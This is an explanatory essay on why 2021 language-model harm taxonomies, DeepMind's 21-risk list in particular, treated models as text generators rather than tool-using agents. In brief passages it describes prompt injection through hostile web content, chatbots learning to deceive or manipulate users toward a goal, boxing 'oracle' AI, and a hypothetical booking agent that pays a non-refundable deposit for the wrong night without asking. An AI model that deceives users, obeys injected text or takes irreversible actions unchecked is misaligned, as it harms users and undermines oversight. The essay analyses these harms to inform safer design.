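# Why 2021 harm taxonomies treated language models as text generators rather than agents

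## Language models, agents and harm taxonomies

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. In 2021 several research groups published harm taxonomies for such models, which are lists of the ways a technology can cause harm, usually grouped by type or cause. Most of these taxonomies described a system that takes in text and returns text. Developers have since connected the same kind of model to browsers, booking systems and company databases. Little has to change around a model for its output to trigger actions in other software, but some of the resulting harms fit poorly or not at all into the 2021 taxonomies.

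### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that sets out a list of 21 risks, write the probability of a sequence w as a product with one factor for each word:

p(w) = p(w1) · p(w2|w1) · ... · p(wT|w1, ..., wT−1)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second word given the first, and the last factor takes account of everything before it. For the sentence "The table is ready", the model needs the probability of opening with "The", then of "table" after "The", of "is" after "The table", and of "ready" after "The table is". If those came to 0.05, 0.002, 0.2 and 0.03 (numbers made up for the example), the whole sentence would have a probability of 0.0000006. That looks tiny, but most strings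 of four words would score far lower, and the comparison is what counts. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the text in the training data scores high. (Real systems mostly work with fragments of words, which changes nothing here.)

Truth does not enter into the formula. "The table is ready" gets the same score whether or not there is a table.

A language model produces probabilities rather than text, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, and a separate procedure draws a word from them. A short program adds that word to the text so far and runs the model again for the next one, until the passage is complete. So even a text generator is a model with a loop of ordinary software around it, and an agent is the same model with a second loop around the first.

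### Prompt in, text out

The usual example of a large language model in 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt a new task without further training. The user gave the model an instruction, worked examples, or both, as text. This text had to fit in the context window, which holds everything the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The "few-shot" tests used as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and the "zero-shot" tests used only an instruction. On one simple task, removing stray symbols from a word, results improved with an instruction, with more examples and with a larger model.

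GPT-3 takes the instruction, the examples and the material to work on as text in the same window. That made it easy to use, but it also allowed what people later called prompt injection, where text from an untrusted source works as an instruction.

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let other companies' software send the model a prompt and receive a completion. OpenAI (2020) described the interface as "text in, text out". By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and it generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. A company named Viable used it to summarize customer surveys and help-desk tickets. Fable Studio used it to write dialogue for a character in an interactive story, and Algolia used it to answer questions from a publisher's archive. These applications produced text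 for people to read. A manager who learned from Viable's summary that customers hated the slow checkout page still had to decide whether to do anything about it.

A person did not always check the output. Someone who put a question to a news archive, for example, could get an answer that no editor had seen. OpenAI required developers to build in safety measures before launch, but the options included rate limits and user verification as well as a "human in the loop", someone who reviews or approves what the system produces. The rule was stricter for people who posted or published GPT-3's text under their own names. Under OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, they had to review each output by hand before sharing it, and a human was ultimately responsible for published content. With or without a reviewer, the text ordinarily had no effect until someone read it and believed it, acted on it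 or took offence at it. A few research systems were already exceptions in 2021.

OpenAI also judged dangerous applications largely by the text they produced. In 2020 it threatened to cut off access for abuses including harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns), all of which work through text that people read. Before an application went live, OpenAI asked how "open-ended" it was, meaning how easily users could generate large amounts of customisable text. None of the five sample questions it gave from these reviews was specifically about what other software the output would trigger, although "How risky is the application?" could have covered this.

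### From text to action

Tool use means that a model's output triggers an operation in other software, such as a search, a payment or the deletion of a file. A developer writes a program that lists the available tools and the format for requesting one in the model's context window. Whenever the model's output contains a request in that format, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools "based on environmental feedback in a loop".

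An agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions, and in this report it is nearly always a language model connected to tools. Anthropic's guide uses the word only for systems in which the model's output determines the next step, and calls a system a "workflow" if the developer's code fixes the order of steps in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts memory, web browsers and a computer interface among an agent's tools, and uses "scaffolding" for the tools plus the code that joins them to the model. In the 2021 papers, a "language agent" was a system that could output only text, which is close to the opposite of what the term suggests now.

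In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree rather than drawing a line between agents and other systems. In their account, a system is more agentic when it can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it, behaves as if it had a measurable objective, makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period, and affects the world without a human in between, which they call "directness of impact". In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching itself, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include.

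Suppose someone in 2021 wanted a restaurant table on Friday and asked GPT-3 to write the booking request, but the draft said "Saturday". They might notice the mistake, or they might send the message and turn up on the wrong night. The mistake would reach the restaurant only if a person sent the message.

Now put the same model in a tool loop, with access to a booking system and to the user's bank card.

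1. The program fills the context window with the request and with descriptions of two tools, one that looks up free tables and one that books them.
2. The model outputs a lookup request, for Saturday instead of Friday. The program runs it. Nothing has happened yet, since looking up a table changes nothing.
3. The program adds the result to the window: a table for four is free on Saturday at seven, with a deposit of £20 a head, not refundable.
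4. The model outputs a booking request for that table. The program runs it, and £80 leaves the user's account.
5. The program adds the confirmation to the window. The model outputs a friendly message to the user with no further tool request in it, and the loop ends.

At step 4, the wrong output becomes an action with no person in between. In both the draft message and the booking request, the model gave a wrong word a high probability. But the draft went to a reader, while the booking request went to a program that runs any correctly formatted request. The error also carried forward, because every factor in the formula depends on all the text before it. Once the Saturday table was in the context window, a request to book it was the likely continuation. In its guide, Anthropic warns developers of this "potential for compounding errors" and recommends extensive testing in isolated environments.

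The developer can add a person at step 4 just by making the program show the user the booking request and wait for approval. Whether a person approves the model's output before the program acts on it therefore depends on how the program is written, and cannot be determined from a description of the model alone.

In practice, people are often involved in what agents do, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' software, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and Claude classified each call separately, without seeing the longer sequence or any review that happened elsewhere.

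The same study found that people give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving any individual action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching but supervising differently. That seems fair for programming, where a bad edit can usually be undone, but this kind of supervision would not have saved the deposit.

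*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at fixed intervention points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under such a rule, an agent could do the table lookup unattended but would need the user's approval before making the payment.

### What a harm taxonomy is for

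In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues illustrated one of their risks with an invented exchange in which a user asks an assistant named Jannine to reserve a table for dinner and Jannine eagerly agrees. The risk is the stereotype of the obliging female servant, which they support with studies of commercial voice assistants. They do not discuss whether Jannine makes the booking, for which night, or with whose money. In a footnote, they explain that all the paper's examples assume a human who supplies a prompt and a model that offers a response, and that the same risk may look different in other uses.

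Omissions from such a list matter because people use it to divide up work. Weidinger and colleagues wanted theirs to guide the research groups that build language models, and to break the risks into pieces small enough to act on. They labelled most risks either "observed", which calls for a mitigation strategy and tools for measuring the model against a benchmark, or "anticipated", which calls for more analysis of how likely the risk is. They also traced risks to the stage at which they arise, which often suggests a remedy. For example, if a model leaks private data because the data was in its training set, developers can clean the training set. Other possible remedies include better product design, limited release and decisions about which applications to fund. The list offers no such guidance for a harm it omits, and so gives nobody a reason to build a test for that harm or pay for a fix.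 Benchmarks existed only in some areas even for the listed harms, so an omitted harm was further still from being measured.

A harm missing from one list, however, can be well known in a neighboring field, and Weidinger and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point that will need updating. No one could have listed every harm, as OpenAI said of its own product in 2020. Chan and colleagues still argue for looking ahead. They say researchers should not overhype what a model can do, but will fail to prepare for the consequences if they understate what it may soon be able to do.

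Four questions make it possible to hold a later harm against the 2021 lists:

1. Which 2021 category comes closest to it?
2. Whom, or what, does that category name as the source of the harm?
3. What remedy does the category imply?
4. What does it leave out?

The category in the DeepMind list closest to the Saturday table booking is misinformation, which includes material harm from false or poor information. In that category, the harm arises when a model assigns high probability to falsehoods and people take its output as fact. This suggests two remedies, a more accurate model and a public that is harder to mislead. But in the booking example, nobody believed anything false until the money had gone. The simple fix is a confirmation step before the payment tool runs. The paper does include product design among its general remedies, but nothing in the misinformation category would lead a developer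 to look there for a fix.

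## DeepMind's list of 21 risks, December 2021

DeepMind published its taxonomy on 8 December 2021, the same day as papers on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a large database of text to improve its predictions. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), which announced all three papers, defined language models as "systems that predict and generate text" and called the taxonomy a "comprehensive classification" of their risks. Weidinger, Irving and their co-authors on the taxonomy made a weaker claim about its coverage, but they saw language models in much the same way, and most of their 21 risks follow from that view.

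### Six areas and their mechanisms

The authors sort the risks into six areas and give each a mechanism, a one-sentence explanation of how its harms come about. In the table, (O) marks risks they labelled "observed" and (A) marks those they labelled "anticipated".

| Area | Risks | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination (O); exclusionary norms (O); toxic language (O); worse performance for some languages and groups (O) | The model accurately reflects natural speech, including the unjust and toxic tendencies in its training data |
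| II. Information hazards | Leaking private information (O); correctly inferring private information (A); leaking or inferring other sensitive information (A) | The model predicts text containing private or safety-critical information that is in the training data or follows from it |
| III. Misinformation harms | False or misleading information (O); material harm from poor information, for example in medicine or law (O); leading users to unethical or illegal acts (O) | The model gives high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information |
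| IV. Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation (A); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (A); code for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use (A); illegitimate surveillance and censorship (A) | People intentionally use the model to cause harm |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on human-like systems (A); exploiting users' trust to get private information (A); stereotypes through an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity (O) | Applications such as chatbots engage a user directly in conversation |
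| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of running models (O); inequality and worse jobs (A); undermining creative economies (A); unequal access to the benefits (O) | Models underpin widely used applications that benefit some groups far more than others |

The first three mechanisms concern the words a model predicts, and the fifth concerns the words it exchanges with a user, so in four of the six areas the harm starts with text. In area IV it starts with a person's bad intentions, and in area VI with the uneven spread of costs and benefits across an economy. Even in area IV, the malicious person usually gets text from the model, such as a fake news article, a scam email or a computer program. Surveillance is a partial exception, because the model sorts other people's writing.

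Some harms on the list can occur without a reader being offended or deceived. In area I, the authors also worry that software that analyses CVs could recommend fewer people from groups that have historically faced discrimination. A rejected applicant would lose a job without ever seeing the model's output. But the authors trace this harm, like most of area I, to unfair patterns in the training data. The remedies they discuss are mainly using better data, or not building a model where good data does not exist. They do not discuss whether a recruiter reviews the software's recommendations.

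Eleven risks are "observed" and ten "anticipated", and the split partly reflects how researchers tested models in 2021. For areas I to III, they mostly sampled a model's text and examined it. In one such test, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. In another, researchers estimated that at least 0.1% of GPT-2's samples were copied word for word from its training data. This method is good at finding slurs and leaked phone numbers, but it cannot find harms that depend on what other software does with the output, because no other software is attached during the test.

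The paper classes all four malicious uses as "anticipated". It does report that a student used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached number one on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, with little or no editing. But it still places disinformation among the risks whose likelihood needed more analysis.

### Where the framing is built in

An appendix to the paper defines a language agent as "restricted to providing only natural language text-output", so an assistant that can spend money is not one. It might still count as a "language technology", a category that includes Siri, Alexa, translation tools and AutoCorrect. But the appendix describes these products as sources of information, entertainment or productivity, and does not mention that some of them carry out commands.

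The appendix takes its definition of a language agent from *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). In that paper, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues contrasted a language agent with a "delegate agent", which acts on a person's behalf. They conceded that the line "can be fuzzy", since someone could connect a language agent's output to physical machinery. The appendix leaves out both the contrast and the caveat.

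The framing is easiest to see in the boxed examples, each a short prompt and reply, that open the discussion of all 17 risks in areas I to V. The first example comes from an experiment with GPT-3, and the others appear to be made up. In one, a user with a sudden headache and double vision asks whether their health is at risk, and the model replies that they are probably just hungover. A note below explains that the symptoms are those of an aneurysm.

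According to a footnote, area VI has no boxes because its risks do not suit "the format of a question-answering language agent". These risks include job losses and data centres' water consumption, which cannot be shown in a prompt and a reply.

The paper's caveat that the boxes are only illustrations, and that a risk may look different in other uses, works better for some categories than for others. A model that reveals someone's home address does similar damage in a chat reply or a public web form. Misinformation is harder to extend to other uses, because that harm depends on someone believing the output. Some harms would not show up in a box. A box for the Saturday booking would show a polite request and a friendly confirmation, and nothing would look wrong unless the reply mentioned the day.

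After the list itself, the authors go through the points of origin, the stages at which risks arise. There are six:

1. the choice of training data, which can contain bias and private information;
2. the model's robustness, by which they mean its resistance to revealing private data from its training;
3. its formal structure and training process, which capture how likely a sentence is but not whether it is true;
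4. the computing cost of training and running it;
5. intentional use, where someone sets out to do a particular task with the model;
6. the accessibility of the applications built on it, which affects who benefits.

The paper introduces these six as junctures "during LM training", although the last two mostly concern what happens afterwards. None of the six covers what a program does with the model's output. In the booking example, the model's formal structure could account for the wrong day. But no entry on the list accounts for the missing confirmation step, because the user meant no harm and the booking program did what its developer wrote it to do.

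The list also has no entry for hostile content that a model reads while someone is using it. For example, an attacker could put text on a web page to mislead any model that reads it. Such text comes from neither the training data nor the user. The entry whose name seems to fit, "Robustness", covers only leaks. Its main remedy is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person.

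"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" mentions attacks on neural networks, but only as an analogy. Under fraud, it compares someone who tests messages on a simulation of a human victim with an attacker who tests inputs on a copy of a neural network. The surveillance box comes closer to describing an attack on the language model itself. In it, a user gives the model a piece of writing and asks it to flag any criticism of the government. People who wrote such criticism would have good reason to fool the model. The paper discusses the harm to these writers, but not what they might write to avoid being flagged.

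"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" warns that knowing where a risk originates only partly shows how to fix it, and that fixes further downstream can be more tractable. This allows for a confirmation step or a filter on incoming documents, but it doesn't help anyone notice that either is needed.

### A reservation, an email and a trojan

Two of the 17 prompts, including the request to Jannine for a dinner reservation, ask the model for something that text alone cannot accomplish. "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" labels the female-servant stereotype "observed" and has good evidence for it. For example, it cites a study of five South Korean voice assistants, all of which had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. It also quotes a UNESCO report on how digital assistants make women the "face" of glitches and errors that come from hardware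 and software. The discussion does cover assistants that make mistakes, but its concern is how those mistakes affect what users think of women.

The paper later uses this stereotype as its example of a risk that product designers can deal with locally. Product designers could also add a confirmation step to a booking. But a designer who started from this category would change Jannine's name and voice, and might leave the payment unchanged.

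The other prompt is a request to start an email exchange with someone, posing as a relative, to get their bank details. The reply is the first email, a chatty note to Susan about chipping in for a birthday present. It is unclear who sends it or who would answer Susan's reply. The authors come close to describing an agent in the discussion that follows. They write that most scams at the time had an automated opening and switched to a human once the victim responded. A language model might keep the conversation going for several rounds and identify gullible people automatically, which would make scams cheaper.

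This is a system that pursues a goal over several steps with less and less human involvement, and "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" deserves credit for recognising it. However, the defence it goes on to discuss is better detection of text written by language models, which would help with a suspicious email but would do less about the software that selects the next recipient.

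In the box on malicious code, a user asks for a trojan, a program that disguises its real purpose, to hack the Panama Canal Authority's computer systems. The model provides "functional or near-functional code". In 2021, a person had to correct a language model's code before it would run smoothly. The paper anticipates future tools that can write simple programs "increasingly autonomously" and with less and less human curation.

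"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" was right about the direction, but it considered only autonomy in writing code. In its example, someone still has to get the trojan onto the Authority's computers, start it, and deal with whatever goes wrong. The paper does not discuss a tool that might do those parts as well, although its forecast suggests one. A tool that needs less human correction has to find its own mistakes, and the ordinary way to find mistakes in a program is to run it.

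The harms the paper names are malware and code for technologies such as autonomous weapons. The one additional threat it discusses under this heading again depends on a human reader. Researchers had found that GPT-2 could write fake reports of cyber threats that expert analysts believed, and such reports could distract the analysts from real weaknesses.

For malicious uses in general, "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" suggests regulation, norms for responsible publication, and keeping the model away from people who want to cause harm. These measures would also hinder someone who wanted a system to carry out an attack from start to finish, so the category is still of some use for that case. But they all concern who can use the model rather than what the model can reach once someone is using it.

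Area V hints at harm that nobody asked a system to do. The paper cites an experiment in which two systems learned by trial and error to negotiate with each other in natural language. They learned to deceive without being designed to, "simply by trying to achieve their goals". The paper concludes from this that a chatbot could learn to nudge or deceive its users, for instance to get private information out of them. Area V does not describe a system that pursues its goal by any means other than talking to a person.

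*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* also covers part of the problem with human oversight. It warns that people who come to trust a chatbot "blindly" may give up effective control, and that its errors may then cause harm that proper oversight would have prevented. Someone who stops reading an agent's requests for approval because the last fifty were fine is in much the same position. But the paper attributes the loss of control to the system seeming human, and an agent with a bank card can cause the same loss of control without seeming human.

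### Declared exclusions and silent omissions

The researchers began the work in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. They called it a snapshot and expected to have missed things. They left out risks they thought were several years off, risks tied to specific applications, and risks from multimodal models, which combine text with other data, such as images. They concentrated on the harms of operating a model rather than training one. They also wrote that it was difficult to foresee every malicious use, and that a language model alone might not be enough to cause some of the harms from such use.

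In the Gopher paper, DeepMind's researchers argued that many harms "may be better addressed downstream" (quoted at the time in the AI newsletter *Import AI 277*; Clark, 2021), through measures such as monitoring, staged release, and guidelines and benchmarks for each application. On this view, whoever builds a booking assistant is best placed to work out what can go wrong with bookings. DeepMind's taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, gives reasons to doubt this division of labour. It notes that research was turning into products quickly, that few outsiders had access to raw models, and that the same organisations often trained the models and built the applications.

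These exclusions explain much of what is missing from the list. In 2021, an attack carried out mostly by an AI system and an agent that worked unattended for days could both reasonably have seemed several years off. A booking assistant is arguably a specific application. To that extent, DeepMind chose to leave these risks out and said so, and it would be unfair to call their absence an oversight.

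But the paper does not apply its rule about applications very strictly. Area V is entirely about chatbots and voice assistants, and other areas discuss software for screening CVs, writing code and finding dissidents. The paper covers how the assistants sound, what users believe about them and what users tell them, but not what the assistants can do.

Hostile content that a model reads at run time does not fit any of the exclusions. The risk does not require images or robots, and it does not depend on a particular application, since GPT-3 already took its instructions and the material it worked on as text in the same window. It may have seemed years away, but "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" does not mention it, even to exclude it.

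The list also omits memory that carries over from one session to the next. The closest passage warns that users may wrongly credit a chatbot with "a coherent identity over time". The paper treats continuity as something users imagine, so it doesn't cover what could go wrong if a developer actually built it.

Tool use in general is a harder case. The definition of a language agent could count as a declared exclusion, since a system restricted to text output cannot delete a file, but the definition sits in an appendix and the paper does not present it as a limit on the risks examined. Readers know that somebody else has to examine a class of harms when a paper openly excludes it, but if the paper never mentions the class, they may assume that the list covers it, especially when the company's announcement calls the list comprehensive.

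### The 2022 version

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, in June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. This version defines its scope more clearly. It covers "raw" language models at the current state of the art and excludes specific applications, with conversational agents as the only stated exception. It refers readers to other work for longer-term concerns. Its exclusion of multimodal models now mentions robotics as well as vision.

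The 2022 paper drops much of the material that made the text-generator framing so visible, including the boxes, the definition of a language agent and the section on points of origin. The mechanisms hardly changed, however, and four of the six still involve text that the model produces or exchanges with a user. The later paper is also less forward-looking about code, because it omits the forecast that coding tools would work "increasingly autonomously". Its discussion of malicious code keeps only the fake threat reports and a warning about cheaper malware that changes its features to avoid detection.

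Two labels changed, with disinformation moving to "observed" and unequal access to the benefits moving to "anticipated". Weidinger and colleagues also merged some risks and split another, which left 20 headings, although the text still gives the number as 21. The split produced a separate entry for nudging, deception and manipulation, where they suggest that a chatbot could learn to exploit people's cognitive biases to achieve an "overarching objective". A system that pursues a goal now had its own heading, but it still acted only through conversation.

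One new piece of evidence doesn't fit well with treating language models as text generators. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant based on GPT-3, had leaked working API keys, which are codes that give one program access to another's services. Weidinger and colleagues list this under privacy, with leaked phone numbers and email addresses. Unlike a leaked phone number, which does harm when a person uses it, a leaked key can do harm as soon as any software presents it, because the service accepts it automatically.

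The 2022 paper discusses models that take in outside text while they run, but only as a remedy. Models that retrieve passages from a separate collection might be easier to update and cheaper to train, and WebGPT, which searched the internet, could support its factual statements with sources. In the 2021 announcement, Rae and colleagues had likewise presented RETRO as a response to the taxonomy because it used less energy in training and made outputs easier to trace. This was reasonable for RETRO, whose passages came from the training corpus. But a model that searches the open internet can find pages written by anyone for any purpose, and the 2022 paper does not discuss what those pages might contain besides facts.

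By then the authors were calling the taxonomy "comprehensive", though they still expected to add further risks. They said they had identified risks through workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers, then reviewed the literature to check for gaps. The review covered gender studies, philosophy, political science, policy papers and news articles, along with research on safety, robustness and benchmarks. They did not name computer security, where programs that act on untrusted input were already a familiar problem.

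## How ethics and alignment researchers both came to describe text output

DeepMind's list of 21 risks described language models as producers of text, a description that two groups of researchers had already reached separately. People who studied language technology and its effects on society used it because, as far as they could see, that was all the models were. People who worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what humans want, saw the restriction to text as a possible precaution. They had spent nearly a decade debating whether a system that could only talk would be safer than one that could act.

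### Text with nobody behind it

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued against building ever larger language models. They presented the paper in March 2021 at FAccT, the conference where DeepMind's shorter taxonomy appeared the following year. Several of their objections don't concern the text a model produces: the energy used in training, datasets too large for anyone to document, and the research effort that goes into beating benchmarks. The argument that gives the paper its title is about the people who read that text.

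Bender and colleagues argue that when two people talk, each intends to communicate something and keeps track of what the other knows and thinks. Similarly, even when readers don't know the writer, they form a rough idea of that person and use it to interpret the words. A language model learns from the form of text alone, so on this view it has no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader. It works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", based on how often they occur together. Any coherence in the result comes from the reader's interpretation.

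Most of the harms in the paper therefore depend on someone reading the text. People may suffer from reading text that demeans their group, and the same text may reinforce another reader's prejudice, which that reader may then act on. Extremists could fill a message board with posts that GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, making a newcomer feel surrounded by like-minded people. In one real case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The consequence was physical, but it happened because people believed the translation.

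Bender and colleagues discuss some exceptions. If a language model is part of a system that classifies text, its biases can affect decisions about people even if nobody reads any text. They call this case "especially pernicious" because neither the user nor the people affected can easily see it. Leaked personal data also does damage whether or not the surrounding text seems coherent. But these cases get a few sentences each in a discussion that they say is mainly about generated text, and both harms come from the training data. Their main remedy is to choose and document that data more carefully. They mention Siri, Alexa and Google Home when discussing who can afford such products and whose way of speaking the products can handle.

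Bender and colleagues come closer to considering the system around a model in a footnote on "controlled generation", where a larger system steers a model's output towards a certain style or topic. They deny that this gives the text any communicative intent, and suggest testing for intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, has accountability for the truth of what it produces. This test works well for an invented biography or a wrong medical answer, but less well for the Saturday booking, because a request to book a table is neither true nor false.

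Bender and colleagues recommended a method that could have turned up harms of that sort. In a "pre-mortem", a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. A team that did this for a booking assistant would have a fair chance of realising that it could book the wrong day. Bender and colleagues also wanted researchers to spend more time on how models would form part of "socio-technical systems", meaning the people, organisations and machines around them. For a booking assistant, these would include the booking program and the bank card.

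### Three ways for a chatbot to do harm

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, looked at chatbots that learn from large collections of conversations and can chat about anything. "E2E" means end-to-end: the model goes straight from the user's words to a reply, without first working out what kind of request it has received. Such chatbots have no particular task, so there is nothing for them to book or buy. The researchers, from Facebook and several other institutions, name three effects:

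- In the *instigator effect*, the chatbot itself produces harmful content. They also call this the Tay effect, after a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down in March 2016 because it produced offensive language.
- In the *yea-sayer effect*, it agrees with something harmful that the user has written, or responds to it badly. The alternative name is the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that turned users' own phrases back on them.
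- In the *impostor effect*, it gives unsafe advice when someone's safety is at stake, for example in a medical emergency.

Testing for the yea-sayer effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a harmful remark, improves on looking at outputs one by one. "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but may be vile as a reply to a hateful remark, so a tester has to look at the exchange. Testers would have found the harms of tool use if they had also looked at what a reply triggers in other software. The researchers had a sound reason not to, because a chatbot made purely for conversation has no such effects.

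One of their own examples, from a 2018 study of voice assistants by Bickmore and colleagues, doesn't quite fit within that limit. A participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri answered that it had set an alarm named after the back pain for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until ten. Bickmore and colleagues rated the potential harm as death.

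Dinan and colleagues classify this as unsafe advice, under the impostor effect. That is reasonable, since the danger came from what the participant believed about alcohol, and an extra alarm is harmless. But Siri also mistook a question for a command and operated another program. If that program had reordered prescriptions instead of setting alarms, the same mistake could have sent someone more opioids, regardless of how they understood the reply.

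The remedies follow from the classification. One is a second model that checks each reply and replaces offensive ones with a stock answer. Another is to make chatbots better at recognising dangerous situations so that they can, for example, consult a human expert. Consulting a person is also a good idea when an agent is about to spend money, but a system designed to detect medical emergencies would not do so before making a dinner reservation.

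### Eighty questions and answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), working at OpenAI, tried to change what GPT-3 wrote. They began with a list of sensitive topics, such as violence, health, religion and terrorism, and chose eight broad categories. For each category, they wrote down a position for the model's text to take. On health, for example, the text should not diagnose or prescribe, and it should oppose unconventional medicine as an alternative to medical treatment.

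Solaiman and Dennison then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects and ten aimed at categories where the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each one in 40 to 340 words. One of the ten was "What makes a person beautiful?", and the answer was essentially that it depends on whom you ask. They used this small collection for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training after the original one.

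To test this, they asked 40 new questions and generated three answers to each. Human raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored it from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position, and software called the Perspective API scored its toxicity. On both measures, the fine-tuned models did better than both the originals and control models fine-tuned on passages from books and Wikipedia, so well-written training text alone did not explain the improvement. The largest models improved the most and lost little of their general ability. Only six of the 40 questions resembled any of the 80 training examples, which suggests that the models had learned more than specific answers.

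This was an impressive result from 80 examples, though the fine-tuning also introduced new biases. The original models' most common words for describing women included a slur and a body part. The fine-tuned models produced words like "Independent", but also "Tomboy".

Solaiman and Dennison treat a harm mostly as a passage of text that takes the wrong position on a sensitive topic. Their toxicity score estimates the probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. The Saturday booking request, "table for four, Saturday, seven o'clock", would pass easily, because its wording is inoffensive and restaurants are not on the list of sensitive topics. Someone could use the same method to teach a model a position like "ask before spending money", but someone working from a list of sensitive topics would be unlikely to think of it. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that they tested only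 a few formats, mainly questions and answers, and that these might not generalise to everything people do with a model.

### A good reason to avoid the word "agent"

Bender and colleagues think a model's text is dangerous because people mistakenly credit the model with a mind. People trust a fluent paragraph because they assume someone meant it and will answer for it. Calling the model an agent would encourage that assumption, and could make it easier for a company to blame the model for something the company had released. They object so strongly to machines that pass for people that they call work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development".

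Dinan and colleagues are less strict about the word "agent" and, like many researchers at the time, call chatbots "conversational agents". But they share part of the worry. They cite research in which users saw chatbots as a different type of interaction partner from a website, and they presume that attributing agency to a chatbot creates its own dangers, since someone in a crisis may turn to it for help. Solaiman and Dennison make no argument about agency and use a model's "behavior" to mean what it writes.

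This reason for caution was good, and it still holds when models are connected to tools. But it concerns whether there is a mind behind the words, and a model with tools can act as an agent without one. A real parrot that repeats a shopping order near a voice-operated speaker might end up buying something. Its owner could ask for a refund and change the speaker's settings without deciding whether the parrot meant it. One can therefore accept everything in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about meaning and still ask what a model's output is connected to. It is hard to tell from these papers whether the caution about minds drew attention away from that question or whether there seemed to be little to ask about in 2021. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about which systems already existed.

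### Oracles and tools

Alignment researchers used the word "agent" freely, and many of them worried that a future AI system might be very capable and pursue the wrong goals. Restricting such a system to text was one way to contain it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this idea in *Thinking inside the box*, using the name "Oracle AI" for a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They assumed an oracle at least as intelligent as a human, confined to a single physical location such as one computer, with read-only access to background information and a way for its operators to reset it. They concluded that oracles might be safer than unrestricted systems but would still be dangerous, and recommended physical controls and research into an oracle's motivations.

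The danger remains because people act on answers. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Oracle AI* also describes a more abstract argument. An oracle has to pick the few correct beliefs out of many incorrect ones, and a process that does this reliably is optimising for something. On this argument, an oracle is limited in what it can do but still has goals. The argument is weaker than it may sound, since a goal of having correct beliefs need not include changing the world, but it explains why some alignment researchers never regarded a question-answering machine as passive.

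The same issue came up in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a powerful AI system could work as a "tool" like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that advanced AI was dangerous, replied that this would leave most of the problem unsolved. A program that searches for good plans still needs a standard for what makes a plan good, and people may not be able to spot the flaws in a plan from a system smarter than they are.

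Part of the dispute was about whether a tool chooses its words for their effect. In a comment thread under *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, someone imagined a program searching for the best way to get rid of a patient's disease. It finds that a report predicting an agonising death would drive the patient to suicide, eliminating the disease at no cost. Another participant replied that this program was still an agent in spirit, because it had selected the report for its effect on the patient's behaviour. A real tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. By that standard GPT-3 was a tool, since training it to predict the next word did not reward it for anything a reader did afterwards. A model trained on people's approval of its answers is closer to being an agent.

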